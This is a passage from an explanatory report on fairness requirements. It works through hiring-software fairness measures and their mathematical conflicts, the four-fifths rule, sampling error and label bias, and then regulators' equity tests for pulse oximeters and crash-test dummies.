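| Why products fail | Unrepresentative or otherwise biased data (112) | Inequality in society (7) |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that fairness work is mostly reactive, with too little attention to the early stages of design. Research has a similar imbalance. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) examines 45 literature reviews in software engineering and lists 39 that discuss changing the algorithm or model, but only two that discuss finding out what the fairness requirements should be.

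These figures count what people write about, which may differ from what teams do. A company might discuss requirements in private and publish only its advice on training models. Nguyen and colleagues' examples of "violations" include Amazon's hiring tool, which favoured men, but they do not establish that its developers had a written fairness requirement. Nobody appears to have collected a large sample of real requirements documents and checked how many fairness clauses a tester could use, or how often the finished products met them.

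### The objection that requirements leave out history and power

Valença and de Souza Santos compared the software reviews with 25 articles from fields such as sociology, law and communication. All 45 reviews define fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes its results, but 23 of the 25 articles treat it as shaped by history, power and inequality. On this view, a system can satisfy every fairness measure and still be unjust, because the measures don't assess the society that produced the data.

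The logistics company example shows why the objection is strong. Suppose that few women apply to be supervisors because managers promoted men for decades and designed the shifts for people who don't have to collect children from school. Software that selects equal shares of the women and men who apply will barely change this. The company can even cite passing the test as proof that it has dealt with the problem. The same managers may also decide what "suitable" means, and applicants have no say in it.

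The comparison somewhat exaggerates how far the two fields disagree. Valença and de Souza Santos looked for work on the social effects of algorithms, including critiques of engineers' approaches to fairness, so it is unsurprising that most of the articles are critical. Many of the engineering reviews also acknowledge that fairness depends on context. However, whether the objection is sound does not depend on how many people make it.

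Van de Poel accepts part of it. He argues that fairness metrics have no clear connection to philosophical ideas of justice and omit important parts of justice, such as fair procedures and proper recognition of people. He proposes starting with a broad look at what could be unfair in the situation, then moving back and forth between general ideas of fairness and specific measures, inventing new measures where necessary. A requirement can also apply to the jobs themselves rather than to software statistics. For example, the company could require at least a third of supervisor posts to have daytime shifts. A tester can check this as easily as an error rate, and it addresses the reason women do not apply.

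A written specification can also help people who object to how the company uses its power. A union can hardly challenge a definition of a suitable supervisor that exists only in a manager's head or in a trained model, but if the company publishes the definition with the reasons for each step, the union can point to the step it rejects. Publication helps only if somebody outside the company can read the document and make the company respond. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect marginalised ones.

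Some critics think even a strong union would not be enough. Seven of the 25 articles argue for refusing some technologies, such as surveillance systems, on the grounds that no design could make them fair. The values hierarchy does not address whether a technology should be built at all. When an audience member at the 2018 lecture asked whether someone who cares about hens should design a battery cage, Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said that his approach does not cover it. The logistics company would likewise have to ask whether software should rank its applicants before anyone starts on the table of requirements.

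## Choosing a fairness measure and a threshold

The logistics company that ranks applicants for shift supervisor jobs could want equal selection rates, equal error rates or software that ignores sex. Each norm has a matching fairness measure, a formula that compares a system's results or errors across groups. Some of the disagreement between these measures follows from arithmetic, so better testing won't always remove it.

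### One hiring round and what each measure reports

Suppose 1,000 men and 500 women apply. Assessors who cannot see the software's scores judge 400 of the men and 150 of the women qualified. The software then picks people to interview:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 320 | 120 |
| Qualified, rejected | 80 | 30 |
| Unqualified, selected | 60 | 35 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 540 | 315 |

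Four common measures use nothing but these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Men | Women | Norm behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Selected ÷ all applicants | 0.38 | 0.31 | Women who apply are as likely to get an interview as men |
| True positive rate | Qualified and selected ÷ all qualified | 0.80 | 0.80 | The software overlooks suitable women no more often than suitable men |
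| False positive rate | Unqualified and selected ÷ all unqualified | 0.10 | 0.10 | Unsuitable women and men are equally likely to get through |
| Precision | Qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 0.84 | 0.77 | Selection is equally good evidence of ability for both sexes |

The supplier can truthfully report that the software makes errors at the same rate for women and men. A rejected applicant can also be right that women are less likely to get an interview, and a recruiter may notice that the women she interviews are more often unsuitable than the men.

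Software libraries call equal selection rates "demographic parity" or "statistical parity", equal true positive rates "equal opportunity", and equal precision "predictive parity". "Equalized odds" requires both the true and the false positive rates to be equal.

Calibration applies to the scores, before anyone sets a cut-off. A score is calibrated if, among applicants who receive it, the same share of women and men are qualified. In the stricter version that researchers often use, the score must also equal that share, so that 70% of the women and 70% of the men who score 0.7 are qualified. Calibration expresses the norm that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Even with calibrated scores, precision can differ between women and men. If most of the selected men score about 0.9 and most of the selected women about 0.7, roughly 90% of those men and 70% of those women will be qualified.

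To check whether the software follows the norm of ignoring sex, the team needs the company's paired applications, which differ only in the protected characteristic, because the counts above don't show what would have happened to a particular woman if her form had said "man". Ramadan and colleagues call software that passes this test "individually fair". Valença and de Souza Santos list a related measure, counterfactual fairness, which requires the prediction to stay the same if the characteristic were different. On a demanding reading, the team would also have to ask what the applicant's career would have looked like if she had been a man, which nobody can tell from a form.

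No formula corresponds to the norm of removing barriers, because someone has to examine the job and the criteria.

### Why the measures conflict

In this example, 40% of the men and 30% of the women are qualified. This share is the group's base rate, written p below. Out of N applicants from a group, the software selects p × TPR × N qualified people and (1 − p) × FPR × N unqualified ones, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Precision, or PPV (positive predictive value), fixes the ratio between the two numbers, because for each qualified person selected there are (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones. Therefore:

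(1 − p) × FPR = p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 0.667 × 0.1875 × 0.80 = 0.10 for the men and 0.429 × 0.292 × 0.80 = 0.10 for the women. The women's lower base rate makes p/(1 − p) smaller, so matching the men's error rates requires a larger (1 − PPV)/PPV, which means lower precision.

Suppose the company insists on a precision of 0.84 for women too. If it keeps their true positive rate at 0.80, their false positive rate has to fall to 0.064. Unqualified men would then get an interview 10% of the time and unqualified women about 6%. If the company keeps the false positive rate at 0.10 instead, the software would have to select 187 qualified women, but only 150 applied.

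Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, so when the error rates are equal, the gap in selection rates is:

difference in base rates × (TPR − FPR) = 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07

To close this gap without rejecting more men, the software would have to select another 35 women, but only 30 qualified women are left. Even if it selected all 30, it would have to select five unqualified women as well. It would then overlook 20% of qualified men and no qualified women.

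Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the equation to explain the dispute between ProPublica and the maker of COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. She analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. Among people the software rated as high risk, about the same share of each group reoffended. When that share is equal but the base rates differ, the error rates must differ too. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Critics thought ProPublica's cut-off for "high risk" was too low, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at the higher cut-off they preferred.

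Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They required calibration in the strict sense, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. Let x be the average score of qualified people and y that of unqualified people. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so for each group:

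p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

which rearranges to:

y = p × (1 − x + y)

If the groups have different base rates, y can be the same for both only if 1 − x + y is zero. Then y is 0 and x is 1, so every qualified person scores 1 and every unqualified person scores 0. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if the predictions are perfect or the base rates are equal. The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so a panel of human recruiters faces the same limit.

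### When the conflict disappears or becomes small

Equal base rates remove the conflict, although they don't guarantee that any particular software is fair. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that one way to meet all their conditions would then be to give everybody the same score, which would be useless for choosing whom to interview.

The conflict is small when the base rates are nearly equal. If 39% of the women were qualified and the error rates stayed the same, the selection rates would differ by 0.7 percentage points and precision by 0.6. A company that allowed gaps of up to five points could meet all its limits at once. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved the converse, that if a set of scores comes close to meeting all three conditions, then either the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

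Better prediction reconciles precision with equal error rates, but it doesn't equalize selection rates. Software that predicted perfectly would select all the qualified applicants and nobody else, so it would select 40% of the men and 30% of the women. The gap in selection rates would grow from seven percentage points to ten.

An employer in the United States cannot avoid the conflict by setting a lower cut-off score for women, because the 1991 law that bars adjusting test scores by sex also bars separate cut-offs. The employer can instead change what the software assesses or try to change the base rates, for example by advertising the job where more qualified women will see it.

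### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for selection rates is the four-fifths rule from American employment law. Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The impact ratio is the group's rate divided by that highest rate. The logistics company passes with a ratio of 0.31/0.38 = 0.82, but the perfect software would fail with a ratio of 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

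That result is less absurd than it looks, because failing only started an inquiry in which the employer could show that its selection procedure predicted job performance. An employer using perfect software could show this easily.

The EEOC first issued guidelines on employment tests in 1966, because employers were using written tests that screened out minority applicants without evidence that the tests predicted success at work. By the end of 1976, the EEOC and other federal agencies had two conflicting sets of guidelines. In August 1978 they settled on one set, which included the four-fifths rule. Historians of testing usually trace the 80% figure to guidelines that California published in 1972. In the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), the agencies call the four-fifths rule a "rule of thumb" and say it is not a legal definition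 of discrimination. They wanted a practical way to concentrate enforcement on serious discrepancies.

The rule therefore came with exceptions. A smaller gap could count as adverse impact if it was both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer had discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap might not count if the numbers were small, or if a recruitment campaign had brought in an unusual pool of applicants. The logistics company could have fallen under the exception for smaller gaps. If the software tended to select women and men at the same rate, chance would produce a gap of at least seven points in fewer than one in a hundred hiring rounds of this size.

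Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, describe how researchers turned the rule into a "disparate impact metric", which programmers then built into popular fairness toolkits with the rule's 0.8 cut-off but without its exceptions. In court, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, and judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance. The metric also compares each group with the majority, whereas the original rule uses the group with the highest selection rate. A toolkit that divides women's selection rate by men's will therefore not flag a disadvantage to men.

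Watkins and colleagues also show that the ratio changes if one compares rejection rates instead of selection rates. Suppose software selects 90% of men and 75% of women. The impact ratio is 0.83, which passes, yet the software rejects women 2.5 times as often as men. When most people are selected, as in a basic eligibility check, the ratio of selection rates can make a large difference in rejection rates look small.

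The four-fifths rule has lost most of its official backing. In July 2026, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the 1978 guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC's vote to withdraw them in December covers the rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC had said earlier that its action would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Employers can still calculate the ratio, and lawyers will probably keep using it as a first check. But a team that chose 0.80 only because the EEOC used it now needs a better reason.

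### Sampling error and small groups

The company's ratio of 0.82 comes from a single hiring round. Another 1,500 similar applicants would give a somewhat different figure even if nobody changed the software. The usual way to estimate this uncertainty is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error depends on the number of people selected and the number who applied:

√(1/155 − 1/500 + 1/380 − 1/1,000) = 0.078

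Multiplying 0.078 by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of about 1.17. Dividing 0.82 by this factor gives the lower end of the 95% interval, 0.70, and multiplying 0.82 by it gives the upper end, 0.95. The data are compatible with software that fails the four-fifths rule badly and with software that treats women and men almost equally.

The interval matters when the company uses the figure to predict how the software will treat the next applicants, which is usually the reason for running the test. If the company only wants to describe what happened to those 1,500 people, there is no sampling error, because it counted all of them.

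Confirming a result close to the limit takes far more data than confirming one well inside it. With the same selection rates, the company would need about 90,000 applicants before the whole interval lay above 0.80. If the ratio were 0.90, it would need about 2,300. A team that wants to test with a practical number of applicants should therefore aim well inside its limit.

The same problem affects the requirement for equal error rates in the company's earlier specification, which allowed a five-point difference and called for 300 suitable women and 300 suitable men. If the software selects 80% of each group, the margin of error on the difference is 6.4 points, so even a measured gap of zero would not show that the true gap was under five. The table gives the sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within the limit, if the software in fact selects 80% of both groups.

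| Largest gap allowed | Qualified people needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,350 |
| 10 points | about 340 |

A requirement should also specify whether software passes when the evidence is unclear. If software fails only when the tester finds a statistically significant gap, a supplier can pass by testing very few people. Requiring the whole confidence interval for the gap to lie within the limit gives the supplier a reason to collect more data. Where a mistake would do serious harm, the supplier should have to show that the gap is small.

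Fairness measures are less reliable for small groups. Suppose 40 of the 500 women are over 55, and the software selects ten of them. Their selection rate is 0.25 and their impact ratio with all men is 0.66, which fails the threshold. But the confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 1.13, and three more selections would have been enough to pass. Measures that count only qualified people use even less data. If 30% of these women are qualified, the true positive rate is based on 12 people.

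Dividing applicants by several characteristics at once quickly produces groups of this size. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands give 30 combinations, or 50 applicants each on average. If the team tests every combination for significance at the usual 5% level, it should expect one or two false alarms even from software that treats everyone alike.

The 1978 guidelines did not require employers to assess adverse impact for groups that made up less than 2% of the relevant labour force. This saved paperwork, but a team that copies the exemption could miss software that rejects nearly everyone in a small group. The guidelines' advice for small samples is more useful. Employers could look at results over a longer period, or at how the same procedure had worked elsewhere in similar circumstances. A supplier with many customers can pool their results if they use the software in similar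 ways. Tests with paired applications also help, because the team can write as many pairs as it needs for a small group. When only 12 qualified women over 55 apply, someone can read the applications of those the software rejected.

### Who decided that an applicant was qualified

True and false positive rates, precision and calibration all depend on the label "qualified", which in this example came from assessors. Suppose 200 of the 500 women were qualified, the same 40% as among the men, but the assessors underrated women and marked 50 of these 200 as unqualified. The software had learned from similar judgements and selected only five of those 50. The table compares what the company would measure with what it would find if it knew everyone's true ability.

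| Measure | Women, by the assessors' labels | Women, by true ability | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share qualified | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Selection rate | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The software misses 37% of suitable women and 20% of suitable men, although it appears to find both equally often. Judged by precision, it looks too lenient towards women when it is too strict. Calibration is no more reliable, because scores that match the assessors' opinions perfectly will understate women's ability wherever the assessors did.

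Selection rates do not use the label, so bias in the label cannot distort them, and the seven-point gap appears in both columns. But the gap alone cannot show whether fewer women were qualified or the assessors misjudged them. The paired test does not use the label either, yet software trained on biased labels can still pass it by marking down career breaks.

A biased label can also create the mathematical conflict. In this version of the example the true base rates are equal, so software could meet every measure at once. A supplier who says a trade-off is unavoidable should first have to show that the difference in base rates is real. The same doubt applies to COMPAS. Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending in such tools as future arrest. If police arrest black people more often for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing.

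Sometimes the label records the wrong thing. Ramadan and colleagues cite a 2019 study of software that many American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The software used the cost of past treatment as a measure of medical need, and it underestimated how ill black patients were compared with equally sick white patients. Using spending to measure illness was a mistake even if the cost figures were accurate.

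The logistics company can check its label by having two assessors judge the same applications separately, with names and pronouns removed, and seeing whether they disagree more about women. It can also replace general impressions with samples of the work, such as drawing up a shift plan when two people are off sick. Similarly, under the 1978 guidelines, an employer could justify a typing test for a typist because typing is part of the job, but could not defend a test of something as abstract as "judgment" on that ground. "Leadership potential" and "a commanding voice" should be treated with the same suspicion.

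### Choosing a measure and defending the limit

Recent publications give little help with specific numbers. Ramadan and colleagues (2025) want each requirement to name a notion of fairness but offer no rule for choosing one. OPM's 2026 rule drops the guidelines but still requires federal hiring practices to be job-related and based on a sound job analysis. The procedure below combines these points with the arithmetic above.

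1. Describe each kind of error and who suffers from it. Overlooking a suitable applicant harms her, so the true positive rate matters most in hiring. A false accusation of fraud harms an innocent person, so a fraud detector needs a limit on false positives. The use of the score matters as well. Chouldechova notes that some offender risk scores lead to a stricter penalty and others to extra support, and being wrongly rated "high risk" is much worse in the first case.
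2. Check the label. If nobody can defend it, use selection rates and paired tests until a better one exists.
3. Check that the team may hold the data. Ramadan and colleagues point out that EU law requires bias audits of high-risk AI systems, while data protection law restricts the collection of sensitive information such as ethnicity. The team needs legal advice before it promises a test that it cannot lawfully run.
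4. Choose one measure as the requirement and report the others. Write down which measures the software will probably fail as a result, and why the company accepts this.
5. Set the limit by its consequences. With 150 qualified women, a five-point gap in true positive rates means that seven or eight of them miss an interview they would have had at the men's rate. If one interview in four leads to a job, the gap costs women about two jobs in each round.
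6. Compare the limit with the alternatives. If another product predicts performance equally well with a gap of two points, a five-point limit is hard to defend. The 1978 guidelines told employers to prefer the procedure with less adverse impact when two were about equally valid.
7. Add a minimum for every group. Otherwise the company could close the gap by overlooking more men.
8. Calculate the sample size and say how to treat an unclear result, before anyone sees the data.

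In some industries a regulator provides the threshold, as the US Food and Drug Administration has in its guidance on pulse oximeters, but the logistics company has to choose its own. It might write: "Of the applicants whom two assessors independently judge qualified from a work sample, the software shall select at least 75% of women and at least 75% of men. The 95% interval for the difference between the two rates shall lie within ten percentage points of zero."

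Ten points is a generous limit. The company would have preferred five, but that needs about 1,350 qualified people of each sex, and with 150 qualified women per round it would have to wait nine rounds for an answer. A ten-point limit needs about 340, which takes a little over two rounds. The company should record this reason and commit to tightening the limit once it has pooled enough results. Otherwise, a later reader might conclude that it considered a ten-point gap harmless.

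## Two worked examples: the pulse oximeter and the crash-test dummy

Unlike the logistics company, makers of pulse oximeters and cars have regulators who decide how to test their products. For decades both industries relied on tests that could miss problems for some groups, and American regulators are now revising those tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a limit on how much an oximeter's error may differ between light and dark skin. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has sponsored a new crash-test dummy modelled on female bodies, but has set no limit on how much protection may differ between women and men.

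### Estimating oxygen from light

A pulse oximeter is a sensor, usually clipped to a finger, that estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of the haemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. A blood sample from an artery gives a more accurate figure, but taking one is slower and requires a needle. The oximeter works from outside the body with two colours of light, as FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters Taking into Consideration Skin Pigmentation* (2024) explains. Haemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs more infrared light and lets more red light through. Haemoglobin without oxygen does the opposite. The device uses this difference as follows:

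1. It shines red and infrared light through the finger. It measures how much of each gets through when a heartbeat has just filled the artery, and again between beats.
2. For each colour, it divides the first measurement by the second. Skin and bone block the same share of the light both times, so they should not affect the result.
3. It divides the result for red by the result for infrared, and converts this number into a saturation with a calibration curve based on tests with volunteers.

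Melanin, the pigment in skin, should cancel out at the second step, but FDA concludes that this method does not fully remove its effect. In theory, if 100 units of red light get through between beats and 98 during a beat, the result is 0.98. Skin that blocks half the light reduces the measurements to 50 and 49, and the result is still 0.98. One likely reason that some effect remains is that the light source emits a range of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. The light that gets through dark skin then has a slightly different mix of wavelengths, which the calibration curve may not fit. FDA lists lasers, which emit a much narrower range, among the possible remedies.

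*Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports similar results from experiments on live pigs, in which pigment made the red signal respond less to changes in oxygen. An oximeter with this fault understates drops in a patient's oxygen, so its readings are most misleading when oxygen is dangerously low.

A weak pulse can make the problem worse. The FDA cites a clinical study in San Francisco in which differences between racial groups appeared when the pulse signal was low. A maker could program its device to show no reading when the signal is low, but would then have to check that people with dark skin do not go without a reading more often than others.

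### Low oxygen that oximeters missed

In 2020, researchers reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that some hospital patients' oximeters showed an acceptable oxygen level while a blood test showed a dangerously low one. According to HospiMedica's *Adaptive Pulse Oximeter Improves Oxygen Measurement Across Skin Tones*, this happened in up to 17% of Black patients, roughly three times the rate in white patients. Later studies linked such errors to delays in deciding who qualified for treatment.

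Race is a rough substitute for skin colour, because people of the same race can have very different skin colours. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the colour of each patient's hand with an instrument. They tested five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service had given to people with COVID-19 to use at home. They compared about 11,000 readings from 903 intensive-care patients with blood samples taken at the same time.

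On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. This difference had a large effect on diagnosis. The health service had told patients at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 1% to 27% of readings on light skin and 8% to 62% on dark skin, depending on the model. People with light skin had more false alarms.

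A small shift in the average can matter this much because many patients are close to the threshold. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 91% and a device's readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of two points. If the device reads one point too high on average for light skin and two points too high for dark skin, 16% of its readings will be above 94% if the patient has light skin, compared with 31% if the patient has dark skin.

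The patients in this study were on ventilators, so the exact rates may not apply to people with milder illness at home. But the result is in the same direction as the 2020 findings, and because the researchers measured skin colour directly, it is harder to attribute to other differences between racial groups.

### How an unequal device could pass

Before 2020, FDA already required makers to test prescription oximeters on people with different skin colours. According to MedTech Dive, its 2013 guidance asked for at least ten participants, at least two of them with dark skin. Makers compared the readings with matching blood tests, and the main measure of accuracy was the root mean square error, which is the square root of bias² + variance. For most sensors, this error could be no more than three percentage points of saturation.

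With only two dark-skinned participants, a device could pass this test despite a serious fault. Suppose its readings have a standard deviation of two percentage points for everyone, and are correct on average for eight people with light skin but three points too high on average for two people with dark skin. The mean squared error is 4 for the first group and 9 + 4 = 13 for the second. Over all ten people it is (8 × 4 + 2 × 13)/10 = 5.8, which gives a root-mean-square error of 2.4 points. The device passes, although its root-mean-square error for the two people with dark skin is 3.6 points.

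The guidance therefore ensured that makers tested some people with dark skin, but it did not require the device to work equally well for them. Makers also used different colour scales to classify skin, so their results were hard to compare.

### The 2025 draft

In January 2025, FDA published a draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, to replace the 2013 guidance. The draft describes a laboratory study in which researchers lower the oxygen in healthy volunteers' blood and compare the oximeter's readings with measurements from arterial samples.

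| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| Skin colour | At least two people with dark skin | At least 25% of participants in each of three groups |
| Overall error | No more than 3% for most sensors | Below 3%, with statistical significance |
| Difference between skin colours | No limit | Separate limits at low and higher saturation |

Researchers assign participants to the three groups by comparing their foreheads with the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades. The groups are shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10. Men and women must each make up at least 40% of every group.

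Two people can disagree about a shade, and a maker could fill the darkest group with people who only just belong in it. FDA therefore adds a check with an instrument that measures colour. The instrument gives a lightness value, L*, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, and a value for yellowness, b*. These give the individual typology angle (ITA), for which ISO's *Medical electrical equipment*, the international standard for oximeters, has this formula:

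ITA = arctan((L* − 50)/b*) × 180/π

Skin with L* = 70 and b* = 15 has an angle of 53°, while skin with L* = 30 and b* = 12 has an angle of −59°. At least half of the people in the darkest group must have an angle of −50° or lower on the forehead.

The maker should collect at least 3,000 pairs of oximeter readings and blood measurements, with at least 20 from each person. At least 30% of the pairs should fall in each of three saturation ranges: 70% to just under 80%, 80% to just under 90%, and 90% to 100%. The analysis should account for everyone enrolled and for missing or invalid readings, so that a maker can't drop the people on whom the device failed without disclosing it.

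FDA then sets three criteria for success. "Bias" here is the statistical kind, the average error in the readings.

1. **Overall accuracy:** the root mean square error is less than 3%.
2. **Difference between groups:** in pairwise comparisons of the three Monk groups, the largest difference in bias is less than 3.5% where the true saturation is from 70% to 85%, and less than 1.5% where it is above 85% and up to 100%.
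3. **Difference by measured colour:** for a 100-point change in ITA at the place where the sensor emits its light, the difference in bias is less than 3.5% from 70% to 85%, and less than 1.5% above 85% and up to 100%.

The maker has to show that the device meets all three criteria with statistical significance. It can use a one-sided test at the 2.5% level or a two-sided 95% confidence interval that lies within the limit. FDA calls the second and third criteria evaluations of "non-disparate performance".

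The stricter limit applies to the range in which doctors often have to decide whether a patient needs help. At a true saturation of 75%, readings of 78% and 81% should both cause alarm, so a three-point gap may affect the patient's care less. This is a plausible reason for having two limits, but it doesn't establish that 1.5 and 3.5 are the right figures.

### From equality to 1.5 percentage points

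FDA does not present its criteria as a values hierarchy, but they fit one well:

| Level | Pulse oximeter |
|---|---|
| Values | Health and equality |
| Norm | An oximeter should detect low oxygen as reliably in people with dark skin as in people with light skin |
| Requirement for the study | 150 or more people, with at least 25% in each skin-tone group |
| Requirement for accuracy | Overall error below 3% |
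| Requirement for equality | Difference in bias below 3.5% or 1.5%, depending on the saturation |

The requirements improve on the 2013 guidance because a device can now fail for overestimating oxygen only in people with dark skin. The limit on overall error also rules out a device that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

But the criteria limit the difference in average error, while the norm concerns patients whose low oxygen goes unnoticed. In the English study, every device missed low oxygen at least five percentage points more often on dark skin at the 94% threshold, even the one whose average readings differed by only 0.6 points, well below FDA's limit of 1.5. The English patients were much sicker than FDA's volunteers, so the figures don't transfer directly. Still, a limit on missed cases would be closer to the norm.

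The criteria also allow readings to be more erratic for one group. Suppose a device has no average error for anyone, but its readings have a standard deviation of two points for two thirds of the participants and 3.5 points for the third with the darkest skin. The difference in bias is zero and the overall error is 2.6%, but a doctor would still have good reason to trust the device less on dark skin. The FDA could address this by applying an error limit to each group separately.

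### Objections from makers and doctors

Industry objected strongly to the number of participants. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders*, reports that the trade groups AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) called 150 arbitrary and pointed out that the international standard recommended 24. They said that commercial laboratories could not run enough studies of this size, and that this might cause shortages, especially of sensors for newborns. MDMA also wanted a more detailed statistical justification for the number.

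A simple calculation supports a larger study. Suppose a device's average error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 0.6 points, so the device can meet the 1.5-point limit if the measured difference is below 0.9. With eight people in each group, the margin is almost 1.5 points, so even a device with no measured difference would barely pass. A study of 24 people would therefore be too small to show reliably that a good device meets the limit, though 150 is not the only defensible number.

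*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) reports a similar problem in tests of 34 oximeters on small groups. Twenty-two devices met the 2013 guidance with 24 participants and 21 met the criteria then expected from ISO, but only one met those expected from FDA. More devices passed with larger groups, and 18 could pass or fail depending on which participants the researchers chose. Only 11 of the 34 read higher on dark skin than on light skin across the whole range, so makers can evidently avoid this fault with existing technology.

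The American Medical Association had a different concern, that buyers would learn from the draft's labeling whether a maker had tested a device on diverse skin tones, but labels might not disclose known weaknesses. It asked for explicit warnings on devices that had given inaccurate readings for particular groups. This seems reasonable, because a doctor who knows about an error can order a blood test sooner.

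AdvaMed also warned that strict rules could lead makers to sell home devices as "wellness" products, which FDA generally does not review, even though buyers may use them to decide whether they are ill. The draft would then improve the oximeters that stayed within its scope but push others out of it.

### Still a draft

The guidance is not final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that FDA made finalising it a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The agency publishes documents in that tier if it has the resources. The 2013 guidance stands until it is replaced, and even the final version will contain only nonbinding recommendations.

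ISO moved faster, publishing a new edition of its standard in April 2026. The new edition requires more participants, a wider range of skin colours, a lower maximum error and a calculation of "differential bias", which ISO defines as a measure of how much people's average errors depend on some factor, such as pigment. Makers therefore have a current standard that addresses equality, but a device that meets it may not meet FDA's draft criteria.

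Two devices that FDA cleared in 2026 show how makers now describe performance across skin tones. In June, Medtronic announced clearance for a processor designed to support more consistent readings across skin tones, and said its studies included people from the full range. In July, Pennic (2026) reported in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* that a new Philips sensor had an error of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones".

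An overall error of 1.6% is well below the limit, but it does not rule out a difference between groups. If readings were two points higher for a quarter of the participants than for the rest, and the standard deviation within each group was about 1.35 points, the overall error could still be 1.6%. There is no reason to assume that the Philips sensor behaves like this, but a hospital that cares about equality should ask for the difference in bias between groups in each saturation range, with its confidence interval.

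An overall error near the limit calls for more caution under the draft. HospiMedica describes ChromaSense, a new oximeter with an error of 2.87% in a laboratory study and no visible bias by skin tone. That error is acceptable under the 2013 guidance, but the draft would also require the upper end of its confidence interval to be below 3%, which leaves very little room.

### Crash tests built around a man's body

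In a crash test, a dummy stands in for a person. Its sensors record forces and movements, which engineers use to estimate how badly the crash would have injured someone. Carmakers then adjust the seat belts, air bags and structure until the results are within the limits. A person whose body differs from the dummy's may get good protection too, but the test provides less evidence of it.

NHTSA first wrote a dummy into its regulations in the 1970s. According to the agency's 2026 report to Congress, *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research*, early designers concentrated on a mid-size man, then scaled that design up to make a large man and down to make a small woman. Scaling gives a dummy the right size but doesn't capture how women's bodies differ from men's in shape, such as in the ribcage and pelvis, or in how they respond to a blow.

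NHTSA credits the standards that use the older male and small female dummies with making cars safer for all occupants, including women. But a woman could still be at greater risk than a man in the same crash, and a test whose female dummy is a scaled-down man might not show why.

### How much greater women's risk is

NHTSA compared deaths of women and men in physically similar crashes. A simple count of deaths would not isolate the protection a car gives, because men and women may drive different cars and have different kinds of crashes. In vehicles from model years 1960 to 2009, women's risk of dying was 18.3% higher than men's. For people in the front row of vehicles from 2010 to 2020, it was 6.3% higher.

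These are relative figures. If a set of crashes would kill 1,000 men, similar crashes would kill about 1,183 women in the older vehicles and 1,063 in the newer ones. The excess fell by about two thirds. NHTSA links the improvement to newer equipment, such as air bags that inflate with variable force and seat belts that limit the load on the chest.

Carmakers achieved this while still using the old dummies, before they had the new female one. But a 6.3% difference remains, and deaths are only part of the harm. In an analysis of injuries that adjusted for factors such as crash type, seat and use of restraints, women had significantly higher odds than men of most injuries of moderate or greater severity. The same was true in frontal crashes alone.

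An important gap remains in leg injuries from frontal crashes. NHTSA found no statistically significant difference for most serious injuries to areas such as the head, chest and spine, and few significant differences in side and rear crashes. These results do not prove that the risks are equal, since serious injuries are less common and a study may include too few to detect a moderate difference.

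Researchers do not yet know exactly why women's legs are more at risk. NHTSA is studying how ankle injuries depend on the distance from the knee to the dashboard, the stiffness of the brake pedal and the position of the foot. Part of the cause may be that shorter drivers sit closer to the pedals. Testing against a requirement that compares women and men would reveal the gap, but engineers would need to know its cause to decide whether to change the pedals, the seat or something else.

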